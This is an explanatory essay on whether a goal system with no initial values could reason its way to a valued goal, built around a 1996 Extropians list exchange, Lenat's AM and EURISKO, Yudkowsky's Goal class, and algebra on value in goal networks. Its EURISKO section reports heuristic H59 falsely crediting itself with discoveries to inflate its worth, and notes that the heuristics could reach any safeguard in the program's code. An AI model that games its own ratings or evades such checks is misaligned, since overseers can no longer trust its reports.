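# Whether a reasoning system can start with no valued goals, and what justification, value and negative value mean for goals

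## The question and the 1996 exchange that posed it

A goal is a state of affairs that a system represents and tries to bring about or prevent through its choices. Its value is the signed number or rank that determines how much it counts in those choices. Most goals depend on other goals. Someone walks to a shop to buy bread, buys the bread to eat it and eats to stay alive, and each of these matters because of the one after it. Anyone who keeps asking for reasons eventually reaches a goal that the person simply has, perhaps because of evolution or upbringing. The designer of an artificial mind could try to build it without any such goal. The result would be a blank-slate goal system, which can represent and compare goals but starts with none that has value. Would such a system, if it reasoned without error, ever arrive at a goal worth pursuing?

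Philosophers disputed a closely related question long before computers existed. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind without desires could learn every fact and still have no motive to act.

The version of the question about artificial minds comes from the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists around Max More. *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995) describes a journalist's visit to the group in Los Angeles, where one member was considering what body he would like after moving his consciousness into a computer. On 14 December 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the list whether a perfect reasoner that valued nothing would ever come to value something. Damien R. Sullivan replied with questions that raise most of the main issues.

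### The argument on the list

The two men had disagreed since the start of the month about "Powers", their word for minds far beyond the human. Yudkowsky expected Powers to behave ethically because he thought life had the same meaning for every observer. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Sullivan, signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), asked whose life he meant, and said that to him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

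Yudkowsky (1996) answered the same day in his own *Re: Singularity-worship*. He argued that any entity that questions all its goals will form the concept of a goal that needs no other goal to justify it, which is what he meant by the Meaning of Life. In his view, the goals that evolution installs do not qualify because they have no justification at all. If the concept of such a goal could override whatever goals a Power started with, the Power would be ethical, and Yudkowsky took this as a reason against building fixed rules like the Laws of Robotics into an artificial mind. Much of his argument therefore depended on what a mind would do after setting aside its inherited goals.

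The aside about vegetarians started a separate thread. Musick (1996), in *Vegetarianism and Ethics*, proposed that "wrong" might mean only "interferes with my goals", and asked whether there was more to ethics than that. Carder-Russell (1996), in *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics*, defended the view that emotions have a logical basis. Carder-Russell had suggested that emotions direct people towards goals such as procreation and self-preservation, and Yudkowsky's question was a reply to that suggestion.

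In *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that human minds act on goals that evolution produced or culture passed on, and that they attach both a "justification" and a "value" to each goal. He then imagined a mind with "Power-perfect reasoning" that "does not give an a priori value to any goal", meaning that it values no goal before any reasoning or experience, and asked whether it would ever correctly produce a goal with a positive value.

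Yudkowsky thought that a reasoning system that starts with no valued goals would produce at least one. If some goal has positive value but the system has not yet identified it, anything that would help achieve that goal has value as a means. Identifying the goal would help, so the system assigns positive value to identifying it and therefore has something to do. Yudkowsky called this an Interim goal because it holds the place until the system discovers the ultimate one.

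The question was whether the system would *correctly* arrive at positive value, but the interim goal has positive value only under an assumption the system has not established. Yudkowsky recognized this gap and defined a non-interim Meaning of Life as a positive-value goal that a system produces from a clean slate, with no hypothetical in the network of justifications behind it. This definition establishes what would count as an ultimate goal, but not that one exists.

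Sullivan replied about three and a half hours later in his own *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics* (Sullivan, 1996). He could not see how justification differed from value, and he asked what a negative value would mean for a goal. He also asked how "Power-perfect" reasoning differed from human reasoning, and whether an architecture without goals was really possible. He had a doubt about the interim goal too, because nothing guaranteed that the search would ever succeed. As his reason he cited the "Halting problem", a reference to Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A mind looking for the ultimate goal might search for ever, with no way of learning in advance that it would.

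Yudkowsky (1996) had replied by 10:06 that evening, again in *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics*. He distinguished justification from value with an example from AM, Doug Lenat's program for discovering mathematics. One of AM's goals had the justification that primes were interesting at the moment, and a value of 500. He defined a negative goal as "something to be avoided". He also wrote that human emotions disturb the evaluation of goals and that human minds did not develop to think about things that justify themselves, whereas a Power can rebuild its own architecture when that architecture gets in the way.

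Yudkowsky answered "Sure" to the question of whether an architecture could lack goals, and named a spreadsheet program as an example. The spreadsheet shows that a system can calculate without having goals. He wrote that a thinking being without goals would be "pretty difficult" to build, though he supposed that one could try. This was only a guess about the engineering, and he did not explain what would make it difficult.

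In his reply to the halting problem, he conceded more than Sullivan had asked for. He wrote that he was troubled mainly by whether an ultimate goal existed, rather than whether the system would find it. If one did exist, he trusted a Power with the right architecture to see it as obvious, as he thought it would see the First Cause, which explains why anything exists at all. The post contains no example of a goal that justifies itself. After five hours of correspondence, the interim goal still rested on the assumption that an ultimate goal existed, which he doubted.

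### Goals, utility and expected value

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, later defined a goal more carefully, as a mental image that guides decisions. The mind projects what the world will be like after a given decision. If the goal is to achieve something, it decides so that the projected world fulfils the image, and if the goal is to prevent something, it decides so that the world does not come to match the image.

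A system values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. Yudkowsky's example of an instrumental goal, from the earlier quarrel, was crossing a room to fetch a tissue. If a tissue turns out to be within reach, crossing the room becomes pointless, but the goal of stopping the itch in one's nose remains.

Instrumental goals are in principle dispensable. Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out in *Re: ethics is knowable* that one can always redescribe an ideal goal system so that it contains only final goals and individual decisions, each judged by whether it will serve those goals in the long run. The intermediate goals save computing power. In the same post he complained about people who show that X serves Y and conclude that everyone must do X, which follows only if Y is desirable. This complaint bears on his own 1996 argument. The interim goal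 is also instrumental, but it is unusual because nobody has yet identified the final goal it serves.

To see where value enters a decision it helps to put numbers in. In a later essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky used the case of someone whose sister has pneumonia and who can either give her penicillin or not. There are two outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to each: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies. The chance that she lives is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of the outcome multiplied by its probability given the action:

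EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The rule is to pick an action with the highest expected utility, so the system gives the penicillin.

Medical evidence can change the probabilities in this sum, P, but not the utilities, U. If the system learned that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities would change and so would the choice, but the utilities would still be 1 and 0. The formula doesn't produce U, which must be set before the calculation can begin. Steve Witham had made much the same point on the list in October 1996, in a message that Brodsky (1996) quoted in *Re: Emotions "vestigial"?*. He said that logic can work out what follows from given premises, but that it takes emotion, which he called "the logic of values", to favour one result over the rest.

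Better reasoning, in this picture, means better probabilities and a more thorough search among the available actions. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. It leaves open whether an intelligent system could have no final goals, and what it would do if it had none.

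### Four meanings of "no a priori value"

Yudkowsky's condition that the system gives no goal an a priori value fits at least four different systems. A restaurant guide provides a simple parallel for each, and the penicillin case shows how the differences between them affect choice.

The system may instead assign every goal a value of zero. Both outcomes for the sister then have utility 0, so both actions have expected utility 0. The actions would also tie if every outcome had some other constant utility c, because the probabilities of each action's outcomes add up to 1, which makes its expected utility c. Learning more about penicillin doesn't break the tie. The rule to pick an action with the highest expected utility still applies, but every action satisfies it.

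A system that does not rank its goals at all is like a guide whose critic has not yet handed in any ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that preference is a comparative attitude, in which one option is taken to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another. Judging two options to be tied is also a comparison, and the unranked system has made none. If two options tie at zero and one then gains even the slightest positive value, the system chooses that one. Without a ranking, there is no tie for that gain to break, and the rule for choosing has no comparison to use.

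The system may also be uncertain about value. It may be convinced that some outcomes have value without knowing which, or may only think it possible that one does. Suppose it gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the sister's recovery has utility 1 and her death 0, and one half to the hypothesis that neither outcome matters. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and withholding it has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the system has a reason to give it. But the system is no longer quite blank, because it weighs possible value by its probability when choosing, before it knows that anything has value.

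Finally, the system may have no place for value, just as a telephone directory lists restaurants but has no column for star ratings. Yudkowsky's spreadsheet is such a system, and so is a program that only reports the two survival rates, 0.9 and 0.3. Neither has a blank rating to fill in, so a programmer would have to add a new part to make either one value something.

Arguments in this debate often switch between these meanings, as the 1996 posts already do. The "clean slate" in Yudkowsky's query suggests a system whose goals all have zero value or have no ranking. His answer begins by supposing that some goal has positive value. This is a natural step only for an uncertain system, since one that was sure every goal had zero value would have no reason to take it. Sullivan's question about goal-less architectures then moved the discussion to systems with no place for value. The spreadsheet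 is an answer to that question, but it is not evidence about a mind that is able to value things but does not yet value any.

A value of zero is especially easy to confuse with "not yet rated". Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Meaning of Life*, posted a few lines of code for a simplified goal, in which a stored value of zero triggers a calculation of the goal's value from other goals. The code uses the same number for a goal that is worth nothing and a goal whose value is still to be worked out. This does little harm in a sketch, but it can decide the result of an argument, because the value of a goal judged worthless is settled, while the value of an unrated goal is still open. Two people can also disagree about whether a blank-slate system would ever act and both be right, if one is thinking of a system that is certain nothing has value and the other of a system that is unsure.

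People have given four main answers to the question. The first is that reasoning can yield an initial goal, as Yudkowsky argued in 1996 with the interim goal, though he later identified a flaw in his argument in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. The second is that some value must be there at the start. Sullivan, writing as The Low Golden Willow (1997), took this position in *Re: The Religion of Arbitrary Value*, saying that he valued learning and his own survival and could justify neither a priori. The third is that reasoning is itself goal-directed, so anything that weighs evidence and draws conclusions is already pursuing something. The fourth is that a system can reason without goals, and Yudkowsky at one point called goals "entirely unnecessary" in *Re: Posthuman mind control*.

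## Justification and value as two separate facts about a goal

When Sullivan asked in December 1996 how justification differed from value, Yudkowsky answered with a goal from AM, a program in which every task carried a list of reasons and a number. Lenat (1976) described it in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*. The program looked for interesting mathematics without being given a problem to solve. It started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and 250 rules of thumb called heuristics. Each concept was a record with about two dozen slots, or "facets", for information such as its definition, examples and worth. Most facets were blank at first. AM repeatedly chose a facet of some concept and tried to fill it in or check it, and in doing so arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes.

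### How AM rated its tasks

AM had thousands of possible tasks at any moment, and a typical run completed about 200. Lenat therefore had it keep an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. A task joined the list only if some heuristic supplied a reason for it. *Agenda* (1978), a later version of the thesis chapter on how AM selected tasks, gives a sample entry for the task of finding examples of sets. The entry has a priority, printed as 300, and three reasons: AM has no examples of sets yet (rated 100), an attempt to find examples of set union failed because AM had no examples of sets (100), and AM recently worked on set union (200). AM took the task with the highest priority unless the user stepped in, and the priority also determined how much time and memory AM could use on the task before moving on.

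The thesis chapter *Heuristic Rules* (1976) explains how AM calculated the priority. A job J consists of an act A, such as checking, on a facet F of a concept C. If the ratings of its reasons are R₁, R₂ and so on, then

Worth(J) = ‖√(Σ Rᵢ²)‖ × [0.2 × Worth(A) + 0.3 × Worth(F) + 0.5 × Worth(C)]

The double bars mean that AM divides the square root by 1,000 and cuts the result off at 1. Suppose the job is to check the examples of primes, and that its four reasons have ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The squares add up to 420,000, the square root is about 648, and the first factor is 0.648. Checking has a worth of 100, the examples facet 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the bracket comes to 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. (The 300 in the sample entry about sets can only be a rough illustration, because its three ratings allow a priority of 245 at most.)

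The formula multiplies the strength of the reasons by the worth of what the job is about. A job's priority is therefore zero if it has no reasons or if its act, facet and concept are all worth nothing, however high the other factor is. If the concept of primes alone had a worth of zero, the priority in the example would drop from 408 to 149, because the act and the facet would still count.

Almost all of these numbers traced back to Lenat, who set the worth of each act and facet by hand and wrote the small formulas that the heuristics used to rate their reasons. One heuristic applies when a test rarely succeeds. AM tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality and found 2 that were equal. The heuristic then proposed looking for a less restrictive concept than equality of lists, and rated its reason at 3 × 242/2 = 363. AM kept the number and an English sentence stating the reason, but discarded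 the formula. It could not analyse the sentence, only compare it with others so that the same reason did not count twice, and print it for the user. Lenat wrote that there was "no justification" for the form of the priority formula, which began as a guess and which he left alone because it worked.

Lenat had also supplied the initial worth of all 115 concepts, with numbers from 100 to 600 and an average of about 200. To test how much these numbers mattered, he started AM with every one set to 200. According to *Results* (1976), the thesis chapter on his experiments, AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order, but each major discovery took about three times as long. AM spent long stretches on aimless work, especially at the beginning, but once it found a productive line of work, it followed that line just as before. Many of the worths ended up close to the values they reached in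 a normal run, because AM raised the worth of concepts that proved interesting and lowered the worth of those that did not. Lenat concluded that when AM had a specific reason for a task, the reason had far more influence than the worths. When he held every worth at 200 permanently, including those of new concepts, the delay grew as the run went on, because AM could no longer record a lasting interest in anything.

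In another experiment, Lenat replaced the priority formula with 100 points per reason for each task. He had expected little change, but AM did much worse. Tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, and AM never chose whole classes of tasks that had only one or two reasons, even if those reasons were good. The reasons put the tasks in a sensible order only when each reason also had a weight.

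AM still started with values in the first of these experiments. Every concept had a worth of 200, and AM kept all of the heuristics, with Lenat's judgement of what makes mathematics interesting built into their ratings. AM recovered from having no favourite concepts, but the experiment provides no evidence about a system that also lacks standards for telling an interesting result from a dull one.

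### A heuristic that awarded itself credit

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) described a successor to AM that, unlike AM, could discover useful new heuristics. It also designed fleets for a science-fiction wargame, winning a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. EURISKO stored more than one kind of value. Its record for a weapon called the energy gun had a "Worth" for how useful the gun was on a ship and a "MyWorth" for how useful the record had been to EURISKO's own research. Both began at 500. Worth fell to 100 once simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the gun harmless. MyWorth fell to 400 because EURISKO had spent time comparing the gun with other weapons, with little result. The command for changing a stored value also took a note on the new value's justification, such as whether it depended on figures the program had calculated hastily.

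One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. Monitoring it, they found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such behavior was hard to prevent because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard in it. Lenat finally moved a small part of the program to where heuristics could not access it.

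H59's value was plainly unjustified. Yet EURISKO's records contained a justification for it, because they falsely listed H59 among the discoverers of many good conjectures. Checking a goal's value therefore requires checking both whether it follows from the recorded reasons and whether those reasons are true. A system that makes only the first check would have passed H59.

Worth in EURISKO also came from a human. During the wargame runs, Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the first tournament win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program.

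### The Goal class of 1997

The "ridiculously simplified" goal that Yudkowsky sketched in his post of 9 February 1997 has parts similar to AM's, though he did not mention AM there. He wrote it as a class, a template for records in a programming language like Java. Each goal has a value, stored as a whole number, and a justification, which lists the other goals it would advance. Each goal on that list has a weight, which a comment in the code describes as the probability that fulfilling the first goal will help to fulfil the listed one. A reason here is a link to another goal, whereas in AM it was a sentence with a rating.

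Three of the goals in the example start with a number and an empty list: survival at 700, reproduction at 400 and embarrassment at −300. A fourth, dressing properly, has no number of its own. It has a link to reproduction with a weight of 0.32 and a link to embarrassment with a weight of −0.74, where the minus sign shows that dressing properly works against embarrassment. The code multiplies the value of each linked goal by its weight and adds up the results:

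400 × 0.32 + (−300) × (−0.74) = 128 + 222 = 350

Dressing properly is therefore worth 350, and most of that comes from avoiding embarrassment.

The code uses zero for both "worthless" and "not yet computed", which can cause an error in the same example. Suppose the system concludes that dressing properly is worthless and stores a zero. The next time it looks up the value, the code treats the zero as "not yet computed", adds up the links and returns 350 again. If the system stores a zero for survival, the value stays zero because there are no links to add up.

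Values can also go out of date. The code calculates the 350 once, stores it, and does not recalculate it from the links. If the value of reproduction later fell to 100, the links would give 32 + 222 = 254, but dressing properly would keep its value of 350. The value would no longer match the justification simply because the program saves time by not repeating the calculation.

If survival, reproduction and embarrassment all had a value of zero, dressing properly would also have a value of zero, as would any goal whose value depended on it. Links in this code pass value between goals but add none, regardless of their number or weights. If the links form a circle of goals with zero value, the calculation never finishes. This seriously limits a blank-slate system. It can add links to work out which goals would serve which others, but it needs at least one value from another source before any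 goal can have a value above zero.

### Which of the two should govern

Yudkowsky was arguing with John K. Clark, another contributor to the list, about what it means to act freely. He claimed that value and justification sometimes conflict, and that in his own case "highly justified goals have negative values for no real reason". For example, someone may have every reason to fill in a tax return and still dread doing it. In the Goal class, the links for the tax return might add up to 350 while the stored value is −200. The code returns −200, because it uses the links only when the stored value is zero. Yudkowsky wrote that his mind was also tuned to follow the value, but that he tried to make it follow the justification instead.

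Clark, as Yudkowsky quotes him, could not understand how anyone decides to do what they do not want to do. He thought that reason is imposed on people as much as their evolved drives are, since both cause them to act in certain ways. He also suspected that Yudkowsky followed justification because he expected it to make him happy. Yudkowsky answered that when he did something he did not want to do, he did it because it was justified, and that he did not care where reason came from as long as it was true. He wrote that a goal had meaning for Clark if it had a high value, and for himself if it was highly justified. He conceded that shutting off his emotions would cripple his ability to reason about goals, because emotions are part of the system that reasons about values.

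Clark could describe the reluctant taxpayer without treating justification and value as separate facts, as someone who dislikes forms but wants more strongly to avoid a fine. This explains the behaviour, but it expresses Yudkowsky's complaint that the dislike is a mistake less well, because on Clark's account the dislike is just another want.

Yudkowsky's own position causes a problem when applied to his code. Suppose a system ignores all stored values and uses only justification. It follows the links from dressing properly to reproduction and embarrassment, but both of their lists are empty, so it has nothing to add up and every goal gets a value of zero. To get any other result, the system has to accept an unjustified number or find a goal that justifies itself. In 1996 Yudkowsky hoped for such a goal, but he had no example of one, and the Goal class has no way to represent a self-justifying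 goal.

### Four distinctions that "justified" can hide

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) suggests how Clark and Yudkowsky could both be partly right. Nagel accepted that whenever people act on purpose, we can say they wanted to do what they did. But he distinguished between unmotivated and motivated desires. Hunger is unmotivated because it just comes over a person. Wanting to buy groceries after finding no food in the house is motivated, because the person arrives at that desire for a reason. A motivated desire shows that there was a reason to act, but the reason need not come from the desire. So Clark could be right that Yudkowsky wanted to do whatever he decided to do, and Yudkowsky could be right that the justification came first and the wanting followed.

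Unmotivated desires look like goals with an empty list in the Goal class, and motivated desires look like goals with links. The match is imperfect because Nagel thought that a reason for a desire does not have to be another desire the person already has. His main example was prudence, in which people have reason to provide now for what they will want in the future, even if they do not care about it yet. The Goal class cannot record such a reason, because its lists accept only goals. A blank-slate system would need reasons of this sort to arrive at a valued goal by reasoning alone, and a follower of Hume would doubt that they can move anyone to act.

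Christine Korsgaard made two other distinctions in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983). The first, between intrinsic and extrinsic value, concerns whether a thing's value comes from its own nature or from some other source. The second, between final and instrumental value, concerns whether someone values the thing as an end or as a means. Philosophers had often combined the two by treating intrinsic and instrumental value as opposites. But a thing can be valued as an end without being intrinsically good. In Kant's ethics, as Korsgaard read it, people seek happiness as an end, yet it is good only on a condition outside itself, that the person has a good will.

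In *Re: Is/Ought boundary*, a post to the Extropians' list, Eric Watt Forste (1996) called getting honey an intrinsic goal if you just happen to want some, and raising bees an extrinsic goal if you only care about the honey. In Korsgaard's terms, these are a final goal and an instrumental goal. Whether honey has intrinsic value is a separate question, and "you just happen to want some" suggests that its value comes from the person who wants it. Forste also noted that some extrinsic goals, such as seeking truth, help with nearly any other goal, so a person could live rationally without a specific long-term aim. In the Goal class, a goal like seeking truth would have to list the particular goals it serves.

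Philosophers also separate normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones someone acts on. Suppose a man gives his sister penicillin because he believes it will cure her, not knowing that she is allergic to it. His motivating reason is the hope of a cure, but her allergy is a strong normative reason against giving it to her. EURISKO's treatment of H59 was similar in that the program relied on credits in its records that gave no real support to the high number.

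To say that a goal is "justified" rather than "intrinsically valued" could therefore be an answer to any of four questions.

| Distinction | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final or instrumental | Does the system value the goal for its own sake or for what it helps to achieve? | Honey; raising bees |
| Intrinsic or extrinsic | Does the value come from the thing's own nature or from another source? | For Kant, a good will; happiness |
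| Unmotivated or motivated | Does the system simply have the desire, or did it arrive at the desire for a reason? | Hunger; wanting to buy groceries |
| Normative or motivating | Does the reason really support the action, or is it only what the system acts on? | The unknown allergy; the hoped-for cure |

Yudkowsky moved between these questions in his reply to Clark. He was discussing where value comes from when he called maximizing intrinsic value the only logical basis for a goal system and dismissed value that varies with the observer. But when he said that highly justified goals have high meaning, he was referring to a slot that records what a goal is good for. In the Goal class, the goals with the strongest justifications are useful means, like dressing properly. A goal with intrinsic value would not need to serve any other goal, so its justification list would be empty, like the list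 for reproduction, a goal evolution installed. The class therefore does not capture the difference he cared about, between an ultimate goal and an inherited urge.

### The designs of 2001 and 2007

Yudkowsky's 1997 sketch gave every goal the same kind of value. His 2007 essay with the penicillin case, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, instead treats final values (which he called terminal) and instrumental values as different data types. A data type specifies what kind of thing an item is, so that a programming language can reject operations that make no sense for it. Utility belongs to outcomes, such as the sister's survival, and expected utility belongs to actions, such as giving her penicillin. Both are numbers, but they are no more interchangeable than wind speed and temperature.

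Yudkowsky applied this distinction to a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. The philosopher says that a mother who cares for her son really only wants to believe that he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky considers this reply a type error, because it switches from the outcomes the mother values to the expected utility of her action. In this model everyone picks an action with the highest expected utility, so her choice does not show that she cared only about her own state of mind. Clark's suspicion about Yudkowsky has the same weakness, because choosing to follow justification does not show that happiness is the outcome someone values.

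The simplest version of the 2007 design has no instrumental values, like the ideal goal system of his 2001 post. Instrumental values reappear when the system represents the steps between an action and its outcome. Someone who wants chocolate may want to get into the car and drive to the supermarket, but wouldn't rip off the car door with a steam shovel if they had lost the keys. Getting into the car loses its value when it no longer leads to the supermarket. In the Goal class, by contrast, dressing properly would keep its value of 350 even if the goals it serves changed.

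The 2007 design does not represent justification separately either. The reason for giving penicillin lies partly in the probabilities and partly in the utilities, and expected utility combines them. If justification means serving the system's own utilities, an action cannot be both highly justified and negatively valued, like the one in Yudkowsky's 1997 example, because its expected utility already takes every such consideration into account. This is an advantage for an ideal decision-maker, but as a description of people the design leaves out the conflict that Yudkowsky had reported in himself. The essay does say that human minds mix the two types of value and probably do not store the full history of their values. People who want to know why they value something often have to reconstruct the justification afterwards, and they can get it wrong.

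*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an earlier and much longer work, looked more closely at what a justification contains. It set out a design for artificial minds that would benefit people and not harm them. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where the side of the road on which people drive is a violent political issue. The Dexters favor the right and the Sinisters the left. Both want to minimize traffic accidents because they value human life, but they disagree about which side is safer. Each position combines this shared goal with a testable belief. A perfectly friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side turned out to have fewer accidents. The Goal class compresses such a belief into a weight like 0.32, which doesn't indicate what evidence would change it. Yudkowsky added that people on this planet would see a moral issue and choose sides partly by their faction's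 traditional loyalty. They would then value driving on a particular side for reasons that had little to do with accidents.

*Creating Friendly AI* also considers whether the highest goals could be justified. The 2007 design does not attempt this, since its utility function is given. Yudkowsky wrote that a "truly perfect" friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all of its programmers had got it wrong. He modelled this on how people grow up. Children use simple rules of thumb to choose between moral beliefs, and later choose between more complex rules. They come to prefer views that are consistent, do not favour one observer over another and avoid circular logic. Such standards can count for or against a final goal without deriving it from a higher one, so they may be the kind of reason that the Goal class cannot represent. But Yudkowsky was describing a perfect AI and had not yet considered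 the compromises of a real design. The imagined AI was also not a blank slate, because however far it revised its philosophy, it still had to match ordinary intuitions about friendliness, such as not killing off humanity.

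## Whether goals that justify one another can produce value from none

Every value above zero in the Goal class comes from a number that Yudkowsky typed in. In December 1996 he had hoped to do without such numbers. He wanted a goal with a positive value whose network of justifications contains no hypotheticals and "makes no outside references". He argued that the system is self-justifying as a whole because it starts with a clean slate. Two weeks later a critic complained that he had never properly explained how ethics differs from emotion. Yudkowsky replied that he had already published precise definitions of the difference between a self-justifying goal system and a set of evolved priorities.

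### The regress of ends

The problem of where reasons for action stop goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. People make bridles for riding, he wrote, and cavalry ride for victory. He argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". He concluded that people must want something for its own sake, which he identified as happiness. He added that people choose honour and pleasure partly for the sake of happiness, but would choose them even if nothing came of them.

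Aristotle argues against endless chains and does not mention circles. Ancient sceptics considered both when they asked what could justify a belief. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) sets out the sceptics' argument, which scholars associate with the Greek philosopher Agrippa. Someone who has to give a reason for every reason can go on forever, stop at a reason without further support, or return to a reason already given. The sceptics accepted none of these, arguing that an endless series never reaches a source of justification, a stopping place is arbitrary, and a circle relies on the claim in dispute.

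A goal can likewise rest on a foundation, a circle or an endless chain. Survival is a foundation because it has a value of 700 and an empty list of reasons. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined an AI, which he attributed to Bostrom, that starts with the goal "maximize joy", which has a positive value and no justification. To build it, Bostrom would have to remove the part of Yudkowsky's design that checks justifications, or apply it only to later goals. The 1996 proposal rules out a foundation because the value of such a goal would be a priori, which leaves the circle and the endless chain.

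### Values in a closed network

Some algebra can test both. The derivation that follows is an original one and not Yudkowsky's, though it starts from the rule in his Goal class. Suppose each goal i has an a priori value bᵢ, and serves each other goal j with a weight Wᵢⱼ. The value of goal i is then

vᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼvⱼ

or, for all the goals at once,

v = b + Wv

Here v is the list of values, b the list of a priori values and W the table of weights. Dressing properly has no a priori value, so the equation gives it 350, as the code does. (In the code a stored value replaces the sum over the links, whereas the equation adds the two together.)

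A blank-slate system has b = 0 for every goal, so v = Wv. Setting every goal's value to zero always satisfies this equation, but the 1996 proposal requires a nonzero solution.

If no goal starts with value, every goal in a finite network without loops is worth zero. The links pass value on but add none, as in the Goal class.

Now suppose two goals support each other. Staying healthy helps a person to earn money, and money helps the person to stay healthy, each with a weight of 0.9. If h is the value of health and m the value of money, then

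h = 0.9m and m = 0.9h

Substituting one equation into the other gives h = 0.81h, which is true only if h is zero. If a programmer entered 100 for health by mistake and the system kept recalculating the two values in turn, money would get 90, health 81, and money 72.9. The latest value would fall below 1 after 44 steps.

With weights of 1, the equations reduce to h = m. Both goals can then be worth 5, or both can be worth −5, in which case the system should avoid each because it leads to the other. If a programmer entered either value, the loop would keep it for ever. A loop with perfect links therefore preserves a value but does not supply one. The shortest such loop is a goal that justifies itself. Its equation is v = v, which every number satisfies.

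In a single loop, goals can have values other than zero only if the weights multiply to 1. Yudkowsky defined the weights as probabilities, so none can be greater than 1, and every link must therefore be certain. (Links can also be certain to hinder, which he marks with a minus sign, but the loop must contain an even number of them.) Few means in real life are that reliable. In networks with overlapping loops, goals can have nonzero values even if the links are uncertain. If each of three goals serves the other two with a weight of 0.5, all three can be worth 5, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. But they can also all be worth −5. Stronger links do not help, because if the weights in this network are 0.9, all three goals must be worth 0.

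Every network of this type has the same ambiguity about sign. If a list of values v satisfies v = Wv, so does the list with every sign reversed, because W(−v) = −Wv = −v. The links can determine how goals compare in value. For example, a fourth goal that serves one of the three with a weight of 0.5 must be worth half as much as that one. But no arrangement of links can do what Yudkowsky had asked for, which was to require a goal to have a positive value.

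Loops matter once a goal has some value of its own. If health has an a priori value of 1 and the links have weights of 0.9, then h = 1 + 0.81h, so health is worth about 5.26 and money about 4.74. The loop multiplies the original value by more than five. This could be reasonable if good health this year brings in money that pays for good health next year, because there is then more health to count. If it is the same health each time, the system has counted it repeatedly. An a priori value of −1 would give −5.26 for health, so the sign comes entirely from the a priori value. With weights of 1, any value is consistent when neither goal has an a priori value, but giving health alone an a priori value of 1 makes the equation h = 1 + h, which has no solution.

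### Endless chains of beliefs and of goals

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that beliefs have a similar problem. If every statement is only probable, and depends on another that is only probable, he reasoned, then the probability of the original statement is a product of endlessly many fractions and goes to zero. He concluded that something must be certain. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, disputed this with him for about two decades. Bertrand Russell used the same argument in a 1948 book, and admitted his mistake the next year after Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter.

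As Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain, Lewis and Russell had left out a term. A statement q can be true even if the reason a for believing it is false, so the correct formula is

P(q) = P(q | a) × P(a) + P(q | not a) × P(not a)

Lewis doubted that the extra term would help, and challenged Reichenbach to show that such a regress could settle on anything but zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without, as far as is known, taking up the challenge. Atkinson and Peijnenburg met it with an example about bacteria, which have only one parent. Suppose a bacterium has some trait with a probability of 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she did not. Then

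P(q) = 0.99 × P(a) + 0.04 × (1 − P(a)) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(a)

The mother's probability depends on the grandmother's in the same way, and so on back. As the line of ancestors gets longer, the result approaches 0.04/(1 − 0.95) = 0.8, whatever the probability for the earliest ancestor. The table gives some of their figures and adds a chain of goals with no value of their own, joined by links of weight 0.95.

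| Chain | Start | 1 step between | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0 | 0.078 | 0.345 | 0.742 | 0.796 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs | 0.7 | 0.710 | 0.743 | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs | 1 | 0.981 | 0.914 | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.8 |
| Purely instrumental goals | 1 | 0.903 | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.006 | 0 |

The formula for the bacteria has the same form as v = b + Wv, with 0.04 as b and 0.95 as W. Each link reduces the influence of the earliest ancestor by 5 per cent but also adds 0.04. Purely instrumental goals have nothing that corresponds to the 0.04, because a mere means to a worthless goal is itself worthless. Lewis's argument therefore works for purely instrumental goals, although it fails for beliefs. A chain of goals like Aristotle's honour and pleasure could also level off at 0.8, since each would keep some value even if nothing came of it. But then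 each would have an a priori value.

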